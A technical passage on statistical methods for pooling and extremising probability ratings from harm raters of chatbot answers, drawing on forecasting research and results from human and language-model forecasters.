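The model gives each rater one offset, but a rater may be strict about one subject and lenient about another. Suppose a group of raters has a mean offset of +1 on medical answers and −1 on violent fiction, and the collection has equal numbers of both. The mean offset over the whole collection is zero, but for an item with h = 0.10, the pooled probability is 23% if the item is medical and 4% if it is fiction.

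An overall calibration check could easily miss this. Among items pooled at 10%, the true chance of harm is 4% for the medical ones and 23% for the fictional ones. If there are equally many of each, about 14% are harmful overall, which looks like a small discrepancy. A developer has to check calibration within each topic to see the problem.

More raters from the same population would have the same two biases. Opposite biases cancel only if they affect ratings of the same items. If one rater is strict about medicine and lenient about fiction, and another has the opposite biases of equal size, their pooled estimate is right on both topics.

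### Errors that raters share

Raters can also make the same mistake on a particular item. Perhaps a chatbot's advice sounds reassuring and none of them knows that the two medicines it mentions interact. In the model this is correlated noise. If each rater's noise has variance σ² and any two raters' noise has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average noise = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The variance of the average noise falls towards zero as n grows if ρ = 0, but it never falls below ρσ² if ρ is positive. If σ is 1 and ρ is 0.3, the average noise has a standard deviation of 0.66 with five raters and 0.55 with a hundred. Even with a hundred raters, an item at 10% would often come out anywhere from 6% to 16%, close to the spread for three randomly chosen raters with independent offsets.

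Raters who disagree can still make correlated errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which pools the forecasts of 15 language models, defines a crowd's diversity by how weakly its members' errors correlate, not by how far apart their estimates are. The raters with offsets of +1.5 and −1.5 disagree widely on every item, but if both miss the drug interaction, both will give that item too low a probability of harm.

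Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, works out what to do with biased and correlated experts. The model starts from the outcome. In terms of harm, each rater's log-odds follow one normal distribution for harmful items and another, lower on average but equally wide, for harmless ones. The rater's bias is the distance from the base rate's log-odds to the midpoint between those two averages. The developer subtracts each rater's bias, works out how far the corrected report lies from the base rate, and adds up these distances with weights:

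combined log-odds = L₀ + Σ wᵢ(Lᵢ − biasᵢ − L₀)

where L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate and Lᵢ is rater i's report. If the raters are equally good and any two have correlation ρ among items with the same outcome, each weight is

w = κ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The coefficient κ is 1 if the developer could accept a rater's report unchanged after removing the bias. It is below 1 for an overconfident rater and above 1 for an underconfident one.

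Suppose the base rate is 10% and two unbiased raters with κ = 1 both report 30%. If they rely on exactly the same evidence (ρ = 1), each gets a weight of one half and the pooled probability is 30%. If ρ is 0.5, it is 40%. If their evidence is independent, it is 62%, because each has a separate reason to move up from 10%. Averaging their log-odds gives 30% in all three cases. Douven mentions that writers have recommended the log-odds mean for calibrated, conditionally independent judgments, but under Kahn's assumptions, those are the conditions in which we should add up the evidence instead of averaging it.

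In the linear-in-log-odds model, every rater responds to the same θ, so averaging is the right way to remove the distortions. In Kahn's model, each rater has partial evidence about a yes/no outcome, so averaging discards some of that evidence. Raters who all read the same short answer probably share most of their evidence, though a nurse and a lawyer may notice different faults in it.

Giving raters full weight also adds their biases together. If two independent raters each have an uncorrected bias of +0.5 in log-odds, Kahn's weights shift the combined log-odds by 1.0, while an average would shift them by 0.5.

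Correlation between raters limits how much a group can know. In Kahn's model, n raters with correlation ρ have an expected movement towards the correct outcome n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times that of a single rater, and this multiple approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With ρ = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than 5. Kahn simulated ten experts with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. A method that gave every expert full weight did as well as the full model when the experts were independent, but its scores dropped sharply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Averaging probabilities did much worse than the full model at low correlation and about as well at 0.5.

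Shared impressions can mislead a majority even when each person reasons correctly. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, consider a signal that 80% of people receive in one state of the world and 70% in the other. Suppose an answer's calm tone reassures 80% of raters if it is harmless and 70% if it is harmful, and half of all answers are harmful. A reassured rater should report a 47% probability of harm, and the others 60%. So even with many raters, about 70% of them will lean towards "harmless" when the answer is harmful. Log-odds pooling then gives 50.7% for harmful answers and 49.4% for harmless ones. Both are barely on the correct side of 50%, and adding raters won't move them further. With many raters, a developer who knew how often each impression arises could tell harmful answers from harmless ones almost perfectly.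 McCoy and Prelec try to get this information by also asking people to predict how others will answer.

### Do people's judgments fit the model?

The evidence for a straight line in log-odds comes mostly from tasks in which the experimenter knows the true probability. In *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020) report that the line fitted well in earlier work by Zhang and Maloney, which covered 20 datasets from 12 studies of probability, relative frequency and confidence. In one of the studies, people estimated how often each letter appears in written English. Zhang and colleagues caution that these fits are empirical regularities, not derived from a theory.

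Their formula ties the offset to the slope:

reported log-odds = b × θ + (1 − b) × (log-odds of p₀)

where p₀ is the one probability that the person reports correctly. A rater with a slope of 0.5 and p₀ = 0.5 has no offset. If p₀ is 0.05, perhaps because the rater starts from a base rate of 5% and adjusts too little, the offset is −1.47. Raters who start from the same place and all adjust too little therefore share an offset as well as a slope.

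Slopes also seem less likely than offsets to cancel. Zhang and colleagues asked 75 people to estimate the share of black or white dots in a display, and to choose between lotteries and sure payments. In both tasks, most people treated small probabilities as larger than they were and large ones as smaller, which corresponds to a slope below 1. About 10% showed the reverse pattern. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* found a similar split among 22 people who tracked a changing frequency. If raters of harm are similar, their mean slope will be below 1 however many raters a developer hires. But slopes vary with the task, and Zhang and Maloney found that one person could show both patterns in different conditions, even when the experimenters mixed the trials together.

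The line may also flatten at the ends. In the bounded log-odds model of Zhang and colleagues, the mind encodes log-odds only within a limited interval and treats anything beyond it as equal to the nearest limit. For the dot task, the fitted interval runs from a probability of about 0.16 to about 0.80. The model therefore gives frequencies of 1% and 10% the same initial encoding, and any difference between the reports comes from a later correction for uncertainty. The bounded model and the straight line fitted the average participant almost equally well, but the bounded model fitted individuals clearly better.

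A flat end would be a serious problem for harm labels because most items lie there. Suppose two raters have offsets of +1.5 and −1.5 and slopes of 1, but both treat every item below 16% as 16%, and no later correction separates those items. The offsets still cancel, but the pool gives 16% whether the true probability is 10% or 0.1%, and no other averaging method could separate these items because neither rater did.

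Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, instead propose that the distortion arises because people combine a noisy internal signal of the probability with an expectation about which probabilities are common. The best version of their model fitted the earlier dot data better than the bounded log-odds model did, even after a heavy penalty for its many free parameters. They then ran a new dot task with 26 people, in which the true proportions clustered around two values. People's estimates shifted towards both clusters, a pattern that a single straight line in log-odds can't produce.

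A rater's offset and slope may depend on the mix of items. If half the items in a rater's training set were harmful but only 2% of the real collection is, the offset measured in training may not carry over. *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (2025) attributes the distortion to noisy inference near the ends of the scale. It found that adding a boundary at 0.5 shifted people's valuations of lotteries by about 15%. It also reports that answers become less variable near boundaries, which it argues log-odds models can't explain. Tong and colleagues include a pull away from the boundaries in their own account, but found that it played only a small part in the dot data. The accounts differ about the mechanism, but in both, the distortion depends on the setting as well as the person.

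In *Let's Gamble* (2019), people read proportions from charts, and a straight line in probability fitted their readings better than a line in log-odds for every type of chart. If raters' errors are constant in probability, averaging their probabilities cancels opposite errors of equal size. For an item with a true probability of 10%, reports of 15% and 5% average to 10%, while log-odds pooling gives 8.8%. But such errors can't stay constant when harm is rare, because nobody can report 5 percentage points below 2%.

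People estimate a quantity in all these tasks except the lotteries, where they are told the probabilities. A harm rater never sees θ and has to form a probability from an answer and a policy. The linear-in-log-odds model is a reasonable first guess for that task. A developer can test it by plotting raters' log-odds against the share of adjudicated items that turned out harmful.

The table applies the conditions to an item with h = 10%, except in the row on independent evidence, where two raters each report 30%.

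| Condition | What log-odds pooling does | Do more raters help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offset 0, mean slope 1, independent noise | Gives 10%, plus leftover noise | Yes, the noise averages out |
| Offsets of +1.5, +1.5 and −1.5 | Gives 15% | No, if the proportions stay the same |
| Three raters, offsets random around 0 with standard deviation 1 | Usually gives 6% to 17% | Yes, the spread shrinks with √n |
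| One rater in three always says 50%, the others' offsets cancel | Gives 19% | Only if the new raters are informative |
| Mean offset +1 on one topic and −1 on another | Gives 23% on the first topic and 4% on the second | Only if they lean the other way within each topic |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.3 | Gives 10% on average, but often 6% to 16% even with 100 raters | Very little after the first few |
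| Two raters with independent evidence both say 30%, base rate 10% | Gives 30%, where Kahn's model gives 62% | They steady the pool, but it still averages their evidence |
| All raters treat anything below 16% as 16% | Gives 16% | No |

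## How extremising works and when a pool needs it

Even if every rater is calibrated, a pool can stop short of what their evidence supports. When two raters with independent evidence both said 30% and the base rate was 10%, averaging their log-odds gave 30%, while Kahn's model gave 62%. Forecasters try to make up such differences by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor d greater than 1:

extremised log-odds = d × pooled log-odds

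Extremising multiplies the average log-odds by d, which raises the pooled odds to the power d. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) pool forecasts this way in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, with d as the only parameter to estimate. The five raters' log-odds for the tea answer averaged −0.95. With d = 1.5, that becomes −1.42, so the pooled probability falls from 0.28 to 0.19.

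| Pooled probability | d = 0.5 | d = 1.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Multiplying the log-odds by a positive number keeps the items in the same order and leaves log-odds of 0 unchanged, so no item crosses 50%. Extremising therefore can't fix a pool that ranks items wrongly or puts them on the wrong side of 50%. A developer who only wants to withhold answers above some probability can get the same result by moving the cut-off. Withholding everything above 20% after extremising with d = 1.5, for instance, is the same as withholding everything above 28% before. The factor matters when the probability itself is used, for example as a soft label.

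Extremising also makes the weights sum to d instead of 1. As a result, evidence that every rater used, such as the user's message about weight loss, counts d times. A developer should add such evidence after extremising.

### Two reasons to extremise

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute the need for extremising to two distortions. The first arises because the probability scale is compressed at both ends, so random errors tend to push an average of probabilities towards 0.5. Offsets of opposite sign have the same effect, which is why the raters with offsets of +1.5 and −1.5 averaged 18% on an item at 10%. The median avoids this problem, and Baron and colleagues suggest that the mean of the log-odds arguably does too. A developer who already pools in log-odds therefore has little reason to extremise because of the first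 distortion.

The second reason applies to all three methods. A sensible forecaster allows for evidence that other people may have, and so gives a less confident probability than someone who had seen everything. Each forecaster is right to do this, but an average keeps everyone's caution even though the group as a whole knows more than any member. (None of this applies if the target is a population share, where extremising would push the split population's 0.76 even further from the correct 0.68 or 0.70.)

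Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of probabilities from two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning it stays too close to the base rate. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful. One rater says 10% every time. The other says 40% for a fifth of the answers and 2.5% for the rest, and both are calibrated. Their probabilities average 25% for the first group and 6.25% for the second, but the true harmful shares are 40% and 2.5%. In both groups, the average is only half as far from 10% as it should be.

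For two raters with equal weights, the proof is short. Code each outcome as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and fit the straight line that best predicts it from the raters' average. If both raters are calibrated, the slope of that line is

1 + (mean of (p₁ − p₂)²)/(4 × variance of the average)

A calibrated average would have a slope of 1. The extra term is positive unless the two raters always agree, and in the example it equals 1, so the slope is 2. Log-odds pooling is also miscalibrated here, giving 21% and 5% for the two groups. The theorem assumes calibrated raters, so it doesn't cover raters with offsets.

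### How much depends on what the raters share

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use coins to show why the reports alone can't determine the extremising factor d. A basket holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. The pooled probability should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The log-odds of 4/5 are twice those of 2/3, so the right d is 1 for the same flip and 2 for different flips, although the forecasters' reports are identical in both cases.

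Their general model starts from a large pool of small pieces of information, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Suppose each of n forecasters uses a share δ of all the information, any two have a fraction λ of that share in common, and the whole group together uses a share δ′. The typical factor by which their average needs extremising is then

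n/(1 + (n − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′))

Satopää and colleagues average on the probit scale, which closely resembles log-odds. For two forecasters who each use 30% of the information, the ideal extremising factor is 1 if they use the same 30%, about 1.8 if a third of it overlaps, and about 2.6 if none does. Each of these values is the middle of a wide distribution, and the ideal factor for a particular item can be below 1 or negative. But Satopää and colleagues prove that, on any non-trivial problem, a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to hurt. They expect a pool to need more extremising when its forecasters are more numerous, expert or diverse, and less when they collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem.

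The first part of their formula has the same form as the result from Kahn's model. For equally good raters whose reports need no individual correction, Kahn's weights amount to

combined log-odds = L₀ + d × (pooled log-odds − L₀), with d = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where L₀ is again the log-odds of the base rate and ρ the correlation between raters. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, arrive at weights of the same form for interchangeable experts, on a more general scale. The factor falls quickly as raters become more alike:

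| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 | 1 |

### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

Developers rarely know the correlation. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore looked for a factor that does as well as possible in the worst case. One can picture an opponent who sees the developer's formula and then decides what each expert knows, so as to make the formula perform badly. For n experts they recommend

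d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

This is 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as n grows.

Someone with all the experts' information could achieve a lower expected squared error than someone who just stated the prior. Neyman and Roughgarden measure a method by the fraction of this reduction in error that it guarantees. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 70.6%, and averaging and then extremising guarantees 76.0%. No other method can guarantee more. With five experts, the guarantees are 20%, 33.6% and 41.2%.

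The factor is a compromise. The best d is 1 if all the experts have seen the same evidence, but it is n in one of the paper's examples, where each of the n experts sees a separate part of the total being forecast. A developer who considered only these two cases would choose 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.67 for five experts.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an expert's information must add less the more of the others' information one already has. (The formal condition, which Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes, is somewhat stricter.) Their counterexample uses two random bits and can be adapted to harm rating. Suppose a chatbot gives the adult dose of a medicine in half its answers and the child's dose in the other half. Half the patients are children, and an answer is harmful if the dose doesn't fit the patient. One rater sees only the dose and another sees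 only the patient's age. Each can only say 50%, although together they would know for certain. Extremising can't help, because it multiplies the log-odds, which are 0 at 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden derived the factor for averages of quantities such as economic growth. Others have since applied it to log-odds, including Hickman and Jacobs (2023) in *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*, a software package from the Forecasting Research Institute. Neyman has been cautious about this step. He doubts that the guaranteed fraction of squared error matters most for probabilities, and would prefer a measure of how far the pool is from the true odds. He is also unsure what the prior should mean in log-odds, and thinks the factor should ultimately come from data.

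The doubt about the prior matters in practice because the theorem relies on each expert's forecasts averaging out to the prior, and in log-odds they don't. In the example with a 10% base rate, the better-informed rater is calibrated, so their probabilities average 10%. But their log-odds average −3.01, which converts to 4.7%.

For any number of raters, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor equals the one Kahn's model gives at some correlation between 0.55 and 0.58. If raters of harm are more correlated than that, the factor is too large for them.

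### Away from 50% or away from the base rate?

Multiplying log-odds by d moves every probability away from 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula instead moves the average away from the prior, which can be the opposite direction when harm is rare. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one even though it is closer to 50%. They note that the earlier extremising methods they review either assume a prior of 50% or leave the prior out. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) also extremises away from the long-run average of the outcome.

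Suppose 2% of the answers in a collection are harmful, and three raters' pooled probability for one of them is 10%. The raters have found something that makes harm about five times as likely as usual. Extremising around 50% with d = 1.42 multiplies the log-odds of −2.20 by 1.42 and gives 4%, so the warning gets weaker. To extremise around the base rate, the developer multiplies only the distance from it:

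L₀ + d × (pooled log-odds − L₀) = −3.89 + 1.42 × (−2.20 + 3.89) = −1.49

This converts to 18%.

| Pooled probability | d = 1.42 around 50% | d = 1.42 around the 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 4% | 18% |
| 30% | 23% | 60% |
| 60% | 64% | 90% |

The two columns always differ by 1.6 in log-odds, a factor of five in the odds, so changing the centre adds a constant to every item's log-odds. Items keep their order. With the base rate as the centre, they also stay on the same side of the base rate, but they can cross 50%. Here, any item pooled above about 24% ends up above 50%.

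The extremising function in Hickman and Jacobs's package multiplies the mean log-odds by d and takes no base rate as an input. That may matter little on questions where yes and no are about equally common. With a 2% base rate, it would lower nearly every pooled harm probability, including most of those the raters had raised above the base rate.

The base rate is the right centre only if the raters started from it. Suppose two raters haven't been told how rare harm is, so they start from even odds, and independent evidence leads each to say 70%. Each rater's evidence multiplies the odds of harm by 7/3, so the two together multiply them by 49/9. If the true starting odds are 1 to 49, or 2%, the result is 1 to 9, or 10%. Extremising their pool with d = 2 around 50% would give 84%. A developer who plans to extremise should therefore tell the raters the base rate and make sure it is the rate among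 the items they see. If a classifier has already picked out suspicious answers, that rate may be far above 2%.

### When the pool should move inwards

Lichtendahl and colleagues also ask when a pool needs anti-extremising. They separate three kinds of information: the base rate, what each expert knows privately, and what all the experts know but the person combining their forecasts doesn't. Private information is a reason to extremise, because each forecast includes the base rate and the combined one should count it only once. Shared information makes extremising less necessary, and can mean that the pool needs anti-extremising instead.

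In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. Before seeing any data, both consider every default rate equally likely. Each then looks at two past loans. The first finds two defaults and says 75%, and the second finds one and says 50%. If they looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the best forecast is 67%. If one default was in both samples, two of three loans defaulted and the best forecast is 60%. Log-odds pooling gives 63% either way. To match the best forecast, d must be 1.26 when the samples are separate and 0.74 when they share a default.

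If two raters both notice an alarming sentence but only one notices the caveat two lines later, pooling their log-odds gives the alarming sentence full weight and the caveat half weight.

Noise is another reason to pull a pool inwards. In the earlier collection with normally distributed true log-odds, only about 36% of the items that a single rater put at 50% were harmful. The best factor for a single rater is about 0.7, applied around the collection's mean log-odds of −2.2, which turns a report of 50% into 34%. The factor rises to 0.92 for the average of five raters and 0.98 for 25. Hickman and Jacobs include a cruder tool for overconfident crowds, which drops the highest forecasts if the mean is above 50% and the lowest if it is below. They note that this goes against the usual advice to extremise.

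### Extremising leaves the offset in place

Extremising can also serve to correct raters whose slope is below 1. If raters' log-odds respond to the truth with a slope of 0.6, dividing the pool by 0.6, which means using d = 1.67, restores the correct slope. But if the raters also share an offset a, then

(a + 0.6θ)/0.6 = θ + a/0.6

so the division enlarges the offset. With a = +0.6, the pool ends up too high by exactly 1.0 in log-odds on every item, which makes the odds of harm 2.7 times what they should be.

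| True probability h | Pool with slope 0.6 and offset +0.6 | After dividing the log-odds by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 33% | 23% |
| 40% | 59% | 64% |
| 90% | 87% | 96% |

The division brings the pool closer to the truth for items with a true probability below 27%, which are the great majority in most collections. Between 27% and 98%, it makes the error in log-odds larger. The effect is worst for borderline items, because the pool puts every item with a true probability between 27% and 50% above 50%, and the division cannot bring it back below. For the item with a true probability of 40%, the pooled probability rises from 59% to 64%.

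Extremising around a different centre would solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a person with a slope below 1 reports one probability, p₀, correctly. For these raters p₀ is 82%, and extremising around it with d = 1.67 returns the true probability for every item. But a developer can't find p₀ from the raters' reports alone, only by comparing the pool with adjudicated items. It is also unrelated to the base rate, which is the right centre when the reason for extremising is that raters hold different evidence.

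### Do raters who read the same text hold different evidence?

Log-odds pooling already deals with the distortion from the probability scale, and a low slope needs its own centre, so the general argument for extremising harm ratings depends on raters knowing different things. People who forecast elections or wars follow different news sources and have studied different countries, but the raters of the tea answer all read the same few lines and the same policy.

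Satopää and colleagues find it implausible that forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and merely make many small mistakes. Their objection seems fair for forecasting, but the idea they reject describes harm rating quite well. They accept that this idea leads to plain averaging, and that averaging works well when people use very similar information.

But they also observe that two people can study the same article and use different parts of it. One rater of the tea answer may be struck by the three weeks. Another may know that honey is dangerous for babies and wonder who has the cough. These are different pieces of evidence, and someone who had both in mind could reasonably be more worried than either rater. Raters also differ in strictness and in how they read an unclear policy, which produces the same kind of spread in the numbers but is not evidence about the answer.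 Neyman suspects that forecasts which barely differ come from people with much the same information, and so need less extremising. With harm raters, it is unsafe to infer that a wide spread needs more, because it may only mean that some raters are strict and others lenient.

Assuming that raters' evidence is fully independent can give implausible results. Suppose the base rate of harm is 10% and five raters each say 30%. If their evidence were independent, the probability of harm would be 99%. It would be 47% with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for five raters, 36% if the raters' correlation were 0.8, and 30% if they had all noticed the same thing. For five people reading one short paragraph, a probability between 30% and 40% seems more plausible than 99%.

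A developer can check this with a modest number of rulings. Among 100 adjudicated items that pooled to about 30%, the harmful share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 30% from 47%. A harmful share above the pooled probability could also arise because the raters share a negative offset, so the developer needs a second group of items that pooled well below the base rate. Those items will be harmful less often than their pooled probabilities imply if the raters hold different evidence, and more often if they share a negative offset.

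A team can also deliberately give raters different evidence. One rater could check the medical claims against a reference work, another could read the user's earlier messages, and a third could look up whether the product mentioned in the answer exists. Their reports would then resemble those of forecasters with separate sources, so extremising around the base rate would be much better justified than it is for five raters who read the same paragraph.

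## What forecasting data show about pooling and extremising

Forecasting questions eventually get an answer, so researchers can check pooling methods against what happened. Most of the tests below use the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Some tests also use log loss, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

### Human forecasters

In the 2014 paper that proposed extremising with a single factor, Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Log-odds pooling had a better Brier score than the average probability or the median, and extremising the log-odds pool gave the best score. But the best factor could be anywhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Extremising turns a pooled probability of 30% into 27% at the low end of that range and 3.5% at the high end, so the data support some extremising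 on such questions but don't show how much is best.

Averaging in log-odds doesn't always score better than averaging probabilities. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two methods scored about the same. The individual probabilities ranged only from 5% to 95%, where the two methods seldom differ much. Recalibrating people's judgments first may matter more than which method is used. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner (2014) found that recalibrating each person's judgments and then averaging them in log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging.

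Two analyses from 2021 used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. The first covered about 850 resolved yes/no questions, with a median of 78 forecasts each, and gave recent forecasts more weight. Log-odds pooling had a log loss of 0.371, compared with 0.393 for the average probability. Extremising with d = 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.117 to 0.116, but worsened the log loss to 0.387, because log loss penalises confident misses more heavily. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 turns a pooled 10% into 0.4%. If the event then happens, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.99, while the log loss rises from 2.3 to 5.5.

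The second analysis covered 899 questions, again with more weight on recent forecasts, and tried smaller factors.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds pooling | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average probability, d = 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds pooling, d = 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds pooling, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, around 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
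| The same factor, around the 36% base rate | 0.106 | 0.340 |

These results are compatible with the first analysis. Some extremising helped, but a factor of 2.5 was too much. The analyst picked d = 1.55 because it gave about the best log loss on these same questions, so its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, about 1.7 for a crowd of this size, came from theory and did almost as well, which is more convincing. Extremising also made the choice of average less important. The gap in log loss between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds shrank from 0.022 to 0.005.

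Centring on the base rate helped further. That base rate, 36%, was the share of these same questions that resolved "yes". Nobody could have known it beforehand, although the share seems to have been fairly stable over time.

Who makes the forecasts, and when, can affect the accuracy of the pooled forecast as much as the formula does. In the first analysis, pooling log-odds instead of probabilities cut the unweighted log loss from 0.439 to 0.410, and giving recent forecasts more weight cut it further to 0.371. Its author also thought that Metaculus forecasters had been underconfident before 2020 and had since improved. If so, an extremising factor fitted to the early questions would be too large for the later ones.

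### Extremising the forecasts of language models

A language model can forecast the same question many times, which gives researchers a crowd at little cost. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, had OpenAI's o3 search the news and forecast each question ten times. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. They then extremised with a fixed factor of 1.73, the limit of Neyman and Roughgarden's formula for very large crowds. (For ten forecasts, the formula gives 1.62.)

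| Correction to the ten runs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None, average probability | 0.1140 |
| d = 1.73 on the average probability | 0.1076 |
| d = 1.73 on the log-odds pool | 0.1085 |
| Correction fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Correction fitted on a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

The fixed factor cut the score by 5.6%, to 0.1076, a larger reduction than averaging ten runs had achieved. However, Alur and colleagues report the same score for their complete system, in which a supervising model looks up facts that the ten runs disagree about, so part of the gain may come from the supervisor.

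They attribute the need for extremising to hedging. In one case, the model was forecasting whether a 14-year-old swimming record would still stand a month later. It estimated a better than 99% chance that the record would survive any given week, allowed for some remote risks, and then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to be safe. On the same questions, the best extremising factor was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

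If each run hedges, extremising a single run should help too. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same factor of 1.73 to single forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could also search the web. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, the Brier score got worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. (One appendix calls the input an ensemble mean, but 0.1517 is the score of the single runs.)

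Noise could explain the difference, since the best factor for a single noisy forecast can be below 1. GPT-5.1's runs seem to have been noisy, because averaging ten of them cut the score by 6.6%, to 0.1417, compared with a 3.6% cut for o3. But the model and the questions also differed, and Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that the scoring penalised overconfidence, which may have changed how close to 50% its forecasts were. Extremising the ten-run average would best separate these explanations, but they did not test this.

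They also tried lowering every probability by the same percentage, which improved the score a little, to 0.1498. GPT-5.1's forecasts were apparently somewhat too high overall, which extremising around 50% can't correct.

### When weights on probabilities beat weights on log-odds

The largest of these comparisons favours averaging probabilities, at least when a researcher can learn the weights from past outcomes. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups. Within each group, they asked whether two weaker models could together match the best single one. They learned a weight for each model on half of the questions and tested the pair on the other half. They combined the forecasts in two ways, applying the weights either to the models' probabilities, with the result capped at 1, or to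 their log-odds.

The learned weights can't be negative, but they don't have to sum to 1, so weights on log-odds can extremise or anti-extremise depending on the data. With weighted probabilities, 28.1% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best single model, compared with only 7.5% with weighted log-odds. With equal weights summing to 1, the results were much closer, at 6.2% for probabilities and 4.6% for log-odds. Slightly more pairs came within 5% of the best model's score with log-odds (33%) than with probabilities (31%). The large gap therefore comes from the effect of the learned weights.

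Neither rule includes an offset. Weights on probabilities can still lower every forecast if they sum to less than 1, but weights on log-odds can't, because they leave a forecast of 50% unchanged. For example, the learned weights for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were 0.45 and 0.23 on probabilities, and 0.40 and 0.41 on log-odds.

| Both models say | Weighted probabilities | Weighted log-odds |
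|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 34% | 50% |
| 60% | 41% | 58% |
| 90% | 61% | 86% |

The pair scored 0.152 with weighted probabilities and 0.173 with weighted log-odds, compared with 0.180 for the best single model in its group. If the models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes" (a shared positive offset, in the terms used for raters), weights on probabilities could correct their forecasts, while weights on log-odds could only move them towards 50%.

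This explanation is an interpretation, because Peng and colleagues did not test a log-odds pool with an offset, but their fitted weights support it. In finance, 82% of pairs succeeded with weighted probabilities and 11% with weighted log-odds, and the best pair's probability weights summed to between 0.54 and 0.82 in every group. In politics, the sums were closer to 1, from 0.81 to 1.00, and the success rates were closer to each other, at 22% with weighted probabilities and 17% with weighted log-odds. In one finance group, the best pair using weighted probabilities gave one model zero weight and multiplied the other's forecasts by 0.54. It scored 0.201. The best log-odds pair in that group had weights summing to only 0.29, which pulled its forecasts close to 50%. It scored 0.246, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

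Peng and colleagues suggest instead that the best single models in finance were weak and therefore easier to beat. That may explain why so many finance pairs succeeded with weighted probabilities, but not why so few did with weighted log-odds.

Lowering the forecasts does not fully explain the result either. When each weaker model was corrected separately with a slope and an offset, the best corrected model matched the group's best single model in 7 of 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so a second model usually added something that recalibrating one model could not. The advantage of weighted probabilities also narrowed with larger pools. With two models, at least one pool matched the best single model in 11 groups using probabilities and in 8 using log-odds. With four or five models, each method did so in 11 groups.

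These data give little support to a fixed factor of 1.73. The weights of the best log-odds pair in each of the 16 groups summed to between 0.76 and 1.58, and in seven groups the sum was below 1. That sum is the factor d, although without an offset it may also correct for forecasts that are too high. Peng and colleagues tried one fixed rule, which weighted each model's log-odds by 0.56 (d = 1.12). It did slightly worse than plain log-odds pooling, and 3.9% of its pairs matched the best model.

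### What carries over to harm labels

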